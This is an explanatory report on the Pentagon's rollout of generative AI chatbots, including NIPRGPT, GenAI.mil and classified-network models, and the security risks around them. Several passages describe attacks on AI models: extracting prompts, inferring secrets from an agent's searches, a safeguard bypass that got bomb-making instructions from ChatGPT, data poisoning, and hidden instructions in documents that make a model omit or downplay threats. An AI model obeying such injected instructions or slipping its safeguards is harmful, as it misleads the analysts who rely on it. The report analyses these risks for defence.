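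Johnson imagines a student at a military college who asks a chatbot for an essay on how China would respond to an exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The request contains no secret, but it shows what the student considers worth planning for, and the follow-up questions show how the student reasons. An adversary with millions of such prompts could learn what American officers worry about most. Johnson compares this to stealing signs in football, where a team that collects a season's worth can learn the coach's habits as well as individual plays.

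Johnson thinks a protected government chatbot solves only part of the problem, because it also gathers the prompts in one place. Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly, and Graham (2026) reported in September that it had more than 2 million users in one week.

Johnson's argument is weakest on how an adversary would get the prompts. He relies partly on training-data extraction, which remains unproven for other users' prompts, so a break-in at the company or agency that stores them is more plausible. An adversary could also watch the searches that an AI agent sends out while it works. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) found that someone who observed an agent's web queries over time could reconstruct private facts about a business, even when each query looked innocent. It also found that agents could be trained to reveal less in their searches. Johnson wants the military to teach officers to write prompts with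 similar care, and to hire testers to look for leaks.

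## What did Lugo want instead, and what did the Pentagon build?

Lugo preferred to bring the model to the data and run it on a system the Pentagon controlled, rather than send prompts to a company's computers. In the September 2023 interview with DefenseScoop, he said the department had not decided whether to build its own models but was already using existing ones "in a containerized fashion — so disconnected from the wild."

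In software, a container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so staff can move it from one computer to another. Whether the program can reach the internet depends on the network where staff install it, not on the container. Lugo evidently meant a model that was both in a container and cut off from the internet. If the supply officer with the list of 60 parts used such a model, the list would stay on an approved system and the model's maker would never receive it.

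By March 2024 Lugo had a firmer view on building models. He said there was "no point" in competing with the handful of companies that made the large general models behind commercial chatbots, because each cost about half a billion dollars and then needed regular updating. He was still open to smaller "purpose-built" models and to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on material from one field. Hicks had said the previous autumn that a few parts of the department had already done this with their own data.

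### The wild, the zoo and the cages

Lugo explained the arrangement most fully on a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), he divides the world into "the wild, the zoo, and the cages," meaning everything outside the Pentagon, the department itself, and closed spaces inside it. He wanted troops to work mainly with tools the department could keep in the zoo or a cage, especially at the higher Impact Levels, where a system has no outside connection.

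Lugo did not want to rule out public tools altogether. He said a chaplain could use one to write a sermon. But people kept asking for "the latest and greatest" models, and those ran outside the Pentagon. Gregory Allen, the moderator, said a model brought inside could quickly become outdated. Lugo agreed and said he had challenged industry to solve the problem.

Only one panelist, Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, used the word "enclave," which means a closed computing environment. Strohmeyer, who ran a series of military experiments for the CDAO, described classified networks that were "enclaved off," where his teams had given LLMs access to classified data. His teams had also just run a logistics test in which participants, only some of whom had a generative AI tool, had to recommend a way to move supplies. He saw promise in using such tools to search public information and write first drafts, but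 he gave no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the tool helped.

After the panel, Lugo described the cages as "sandboxes," test areas where staff could try approved models on real department data. "You need a place to play that is safe," he said in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*. Each trial would begin with a hypothesis about how the tool would help with a particular job. Alpha-1, a new CDAO budget line for shared AI services that Lugo also managed, was to fund the sandboxes. He expected them "soon," but the CDAO still listed experimental environments among its next steps that December, so they probably weren't in wide use before the task force closed.

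The task force had counted more than 180 proposed uses in autumn 2023 and close to 230 by the following March. They came from junior enlisted personnel as well as Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. In February 2024 Lugo estimated that roughly 60% of the requests were only for a chatbot, Nextgov reported. That made isolation more practical, because one shared tool could meet most of the requests.

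### When is a model good enough?

An isolated model can still make mistakes. Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarizes email but leaves out the one message telling an officer to be at a meeting with the boss. He told DefenseScoop in November 2023 that, to address this problem, the CDAO had asked the task force for "acceptability criteria," which would set how well a model had to perform for a given use, and a "maturity model," which would grade how well each model actually performed.

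Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which may be mature enough for some road conditions but not others. The department would likewise approve a model for particular uses. An office summarizing routine email might tolerate an occasional omission, while one summarizing threat reports would set a higher standard, so the same model could be acceptable to the first office but not the second.

The comparison fits accuracy better than security, because an adversary might deliberately look for ways to make a model fail, whereas a driving hazard like rain isn't deliberate. A model that performs well in ordinary tests can therefore still fail when someone is trying to manipulate it.

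Red teams, testers who attack a system as an adversary would, are meant to find such failures. Lugo said in February 2024 that the department had assigned some to look for vulnerabilities in AI models, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper also reported that a Pentagon research program had already gotten bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by bypassing its safeguards. The same week, Scale AI announced it would build tests for the department to measure whether LLMs gave accurate and relevant answers in military terms.

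The testing continued after Lugo's unit closed. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in January on a CDAO pilot that had exposed LLM biases that could affect military health care. But the task force's final summary listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems. Without good tests, nobody could reliably say which models met Lugo's criteria.

### The task force's final advice

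The CDAO published that summary in December 2024. It proposed closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. Its main security recommendation was to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, chatbots that the Air Force and the Army had built for their own networks, so that curious employees would have an alternative to commercial services. The stated purpose was to avoid "inadvertent spills through employee queries." The summary does not quote Lugo, but this recommendation follows from what he had been saying.

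This was close to Chaillan's objection to the Space Force pause, that people who lose an approved tool will use an unapproved one. The summary also treated data spills as the result of lacking a safe tool, and proposed giving people one where they could enter the information the 2023 rules had told them not to type.

The authors expected computing power to be a problem because even the most advanced pilot projects were short of it. They wanted the department to estimate how much classified cloud computing it would need. They also wanted licenses for the most capable commercial models on military networks, which Lugo had challenged industry to make possible.

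### NIPRGPT and its limits

The Air Force Research Laboratory had released NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the military's main unclassified network. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) put it at IL5, the level for CUI. Users still could not enter classified information, export-controlled data, or personal and health information. The system could not access anything outside the department's authorized boundaries, and it logged and audited every interaction. The FAQ also warned that combining data could make it more sensitive, so the Air Force did not think an approved chatbot solved that problem.

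According to the FAQ, a certified Defense Department red team extensively tested both the system and its models. The FAQ gives no results, and it treats details of the system's defenses as CUI. There are good reasons for that, but outsiders have to take the Air Force's word for how well NIPRGPT did in the tests.

In April 2025, four months after the CDAO recommended expanding NIPRGPT, two services disagreed about whether to allow it. The Army blocked it from its own networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. An Army technology official said the service was moving from experiments to full use and needed firmer rules.

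The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, earlier than planned, after more than 700,000 people had used it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had about three weeks to move their work, with no export tool and no clear guidance on what would happen to the data they left behind. An Air Force spokesperson said a plan for the data was being finalized. Running a chatbot on a government system keeps prompts away from a public service, but it leaves the government with a large store of them to protect and eventually delete.

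### GenAI.mil

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the replacement, GenAI.mil, in a memo on 9 December 2025. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) described a service that had features from Google's Gemini and was authorized to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI). It was open to about three million service members, civilians and contractors.

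GenAI.mil is only partly what Lugo had in mind. It runs at IL5, but its version of Gemini is "web-grounded against Google Search," as the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) put it at the launch. The model checks its answers against search results, which should make it more accurate and current but also connects it to the open internet. The safeguards on that connection are important because a search query can send part of a prompt outside the system, and a web page can contain hostile text that the model then reads.

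The services that had been most cautious in 2023 adopted GenAI.mil quickly. In a memo of 28 January 2026, the Navy ordered every command to move to the platform by 30 April, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). Commands also had to report all the generative AI they were using or planning to use, on classified and unclassified systems, according to Executive Gov. The order is arguably the approval Rathbun was awaiting in the 2023 memo.

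Users still may not enter personal or health information into GenAI.mil. A sailor who pasted a personnel file into it would be breaking a rule, though the file would now be on a government-approved system.

The Air Force and Space Force adopted the platform at about the same time, roughly 28 months after Costa's pause. By early February every service except the Coast Guard had made it the preferred tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine called it the only approved AI platform, but DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that the Army would keep access to its older models. Users and experts told DefenseScoop they worried about leaks and about adversaries "poisoning" training data by planting false or harmful material in it. They also saw little sign of rigorous evaluation before Hegseth told nearly everyone to use the platform.

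That last complaint relates directly to Lugo's plan to match each model to a use. The Pentagon instead gave the whole workforce one general chatbot and left people to find uses for it. This may have been the quickest way to meet demand, since 60% of the early requests were for a chatbot, but it moved much of the judgment about acceptable risk from testers to users.

OpenAI's version took longer. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, and work on a version for CUI began that month. An OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), but ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August. Companies release new models every few months, so after a half-year wait, Lugo's worry about stale models still applies. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work such as planning and logistics. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),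 in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that it keeps data within its own environment and that the data is not used to train models. If so, a stranger could not extract another user's prompt in the way Lugo feared.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, joined the same day. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by late September and about half a million used it nearly every day. The 1.7 million total is hard to reconcile with the 2 million users in one week that Graham reported a day later, but the two officials may have been counting differently. Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second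 Trump administration began in January 2025. That is probably too low, because NIPRGPT alone had reached 80,000 users in its first three months, by about September 2024.

### Onto the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers IL6, the level for secret information, and the higher IL7. Mazol said in September that the department would put leading models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which limit information to a short list of approved people.

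A model kept in a closed environment still depends on the company that made it. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using for classified work, was not among the eight. It had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge ruled in August that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless." In September, officials still expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

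Computing power is also still a constraint. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September, "We don't have the capacity." He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job. This is similar to Lugo's idea of matching a model to a use, although Stanley's reason was cost.

### Hidden instructions on a closed network

Isolation keeps prompts off public services, but it is less clear what it does about prompt injection through the documents a model reads.

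The Wharton professor Serguei Netessine and Andrew Stiles take the most optimistic view in their Mack Institute report, *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*. They consider "prompt manipulation," in which a user words a request to get around a model's restrictions, less of a concern on classified networks, because existing barriers separate those networks and admit only cleared personnel.

That is true, but the barriers control who can type, and an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to type anything. The Mack Institute report itself warns on the next page that attackers could hide directives in data a model reads and use them to corrupt national security data. Intelligence agencies deliberately collect foreign documents, and when an analyst brings one onto a secret network, any hidden instructions come with it.

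A closed network limits the damage because the model cannot send files out. But instructions to leave a paragraph out of a summary, or to describe a threat as minor, can still work. The analyst might also be less suspicious of an answer from a secret system.

In *Securing Intelligence*, a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for "air-gapped" AI, which has no link to outside networks. They count prompt injection among the risks of models that companies run in the cloud. An air gap would cut off an attacker's easiest ways in and out, though people would still have to carry files across it to keep the system useful.

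The risk grows when models can act, because an agent that can edit records or send messages within the department could do harm without reaching the internet. Department personnel had created hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil by May 2026, according to the announcement of the classified-network agreements. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a critical commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that each new connection and set of credentials gives an attacker another place to probe, and that no accreditation process can predict what users will do over millions of interactions.

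### Who may see what

Everyone on a secret network has a clearance, but officials also limit each file to people who need it for their work. A chatbot that searches a shared archive could bypass those limits and show a logistics officer a report meant for a few intelligence analysts, even if nothing left the network.

If the model only looks things up, the system can protect restricted documents reasonably well by checking what each user is allowed to open before it gives the model any documents. The model then has nothing forbidden to repeat. NIPRGPT worked on a similar principle, keeping uploaded documents private unless the user shared them. The check works only if the permissions are correct, and in a large organization with old shared drives they often aren't.

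The remedy fails if the model was trained on the files. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read such data but were not trained on it, according to The Decoder. The training would happen in a secure data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it.

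Those measures protect the data from outsiders, but insiders are the larger difficulty. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the model itself, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The system would then have no separate file to withhold. According to the Mack Institute report, a model trained on classified information may base answers on it without reciting it, so a filter that looks for copied passages would miss some disclosures. The extraction methods that researchers have used on commercial models might also work for a curious employee with a valid login.

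The department could reduce the risk by training separate models for separate groups, but that would take more computing power, which it already lacks. It could also keep classified files out of training and have the model look them up, though the answers might be less detailed. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that once people put information into a system not designed for it, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean." The Pentagon planned to try the training on unclassified data first.
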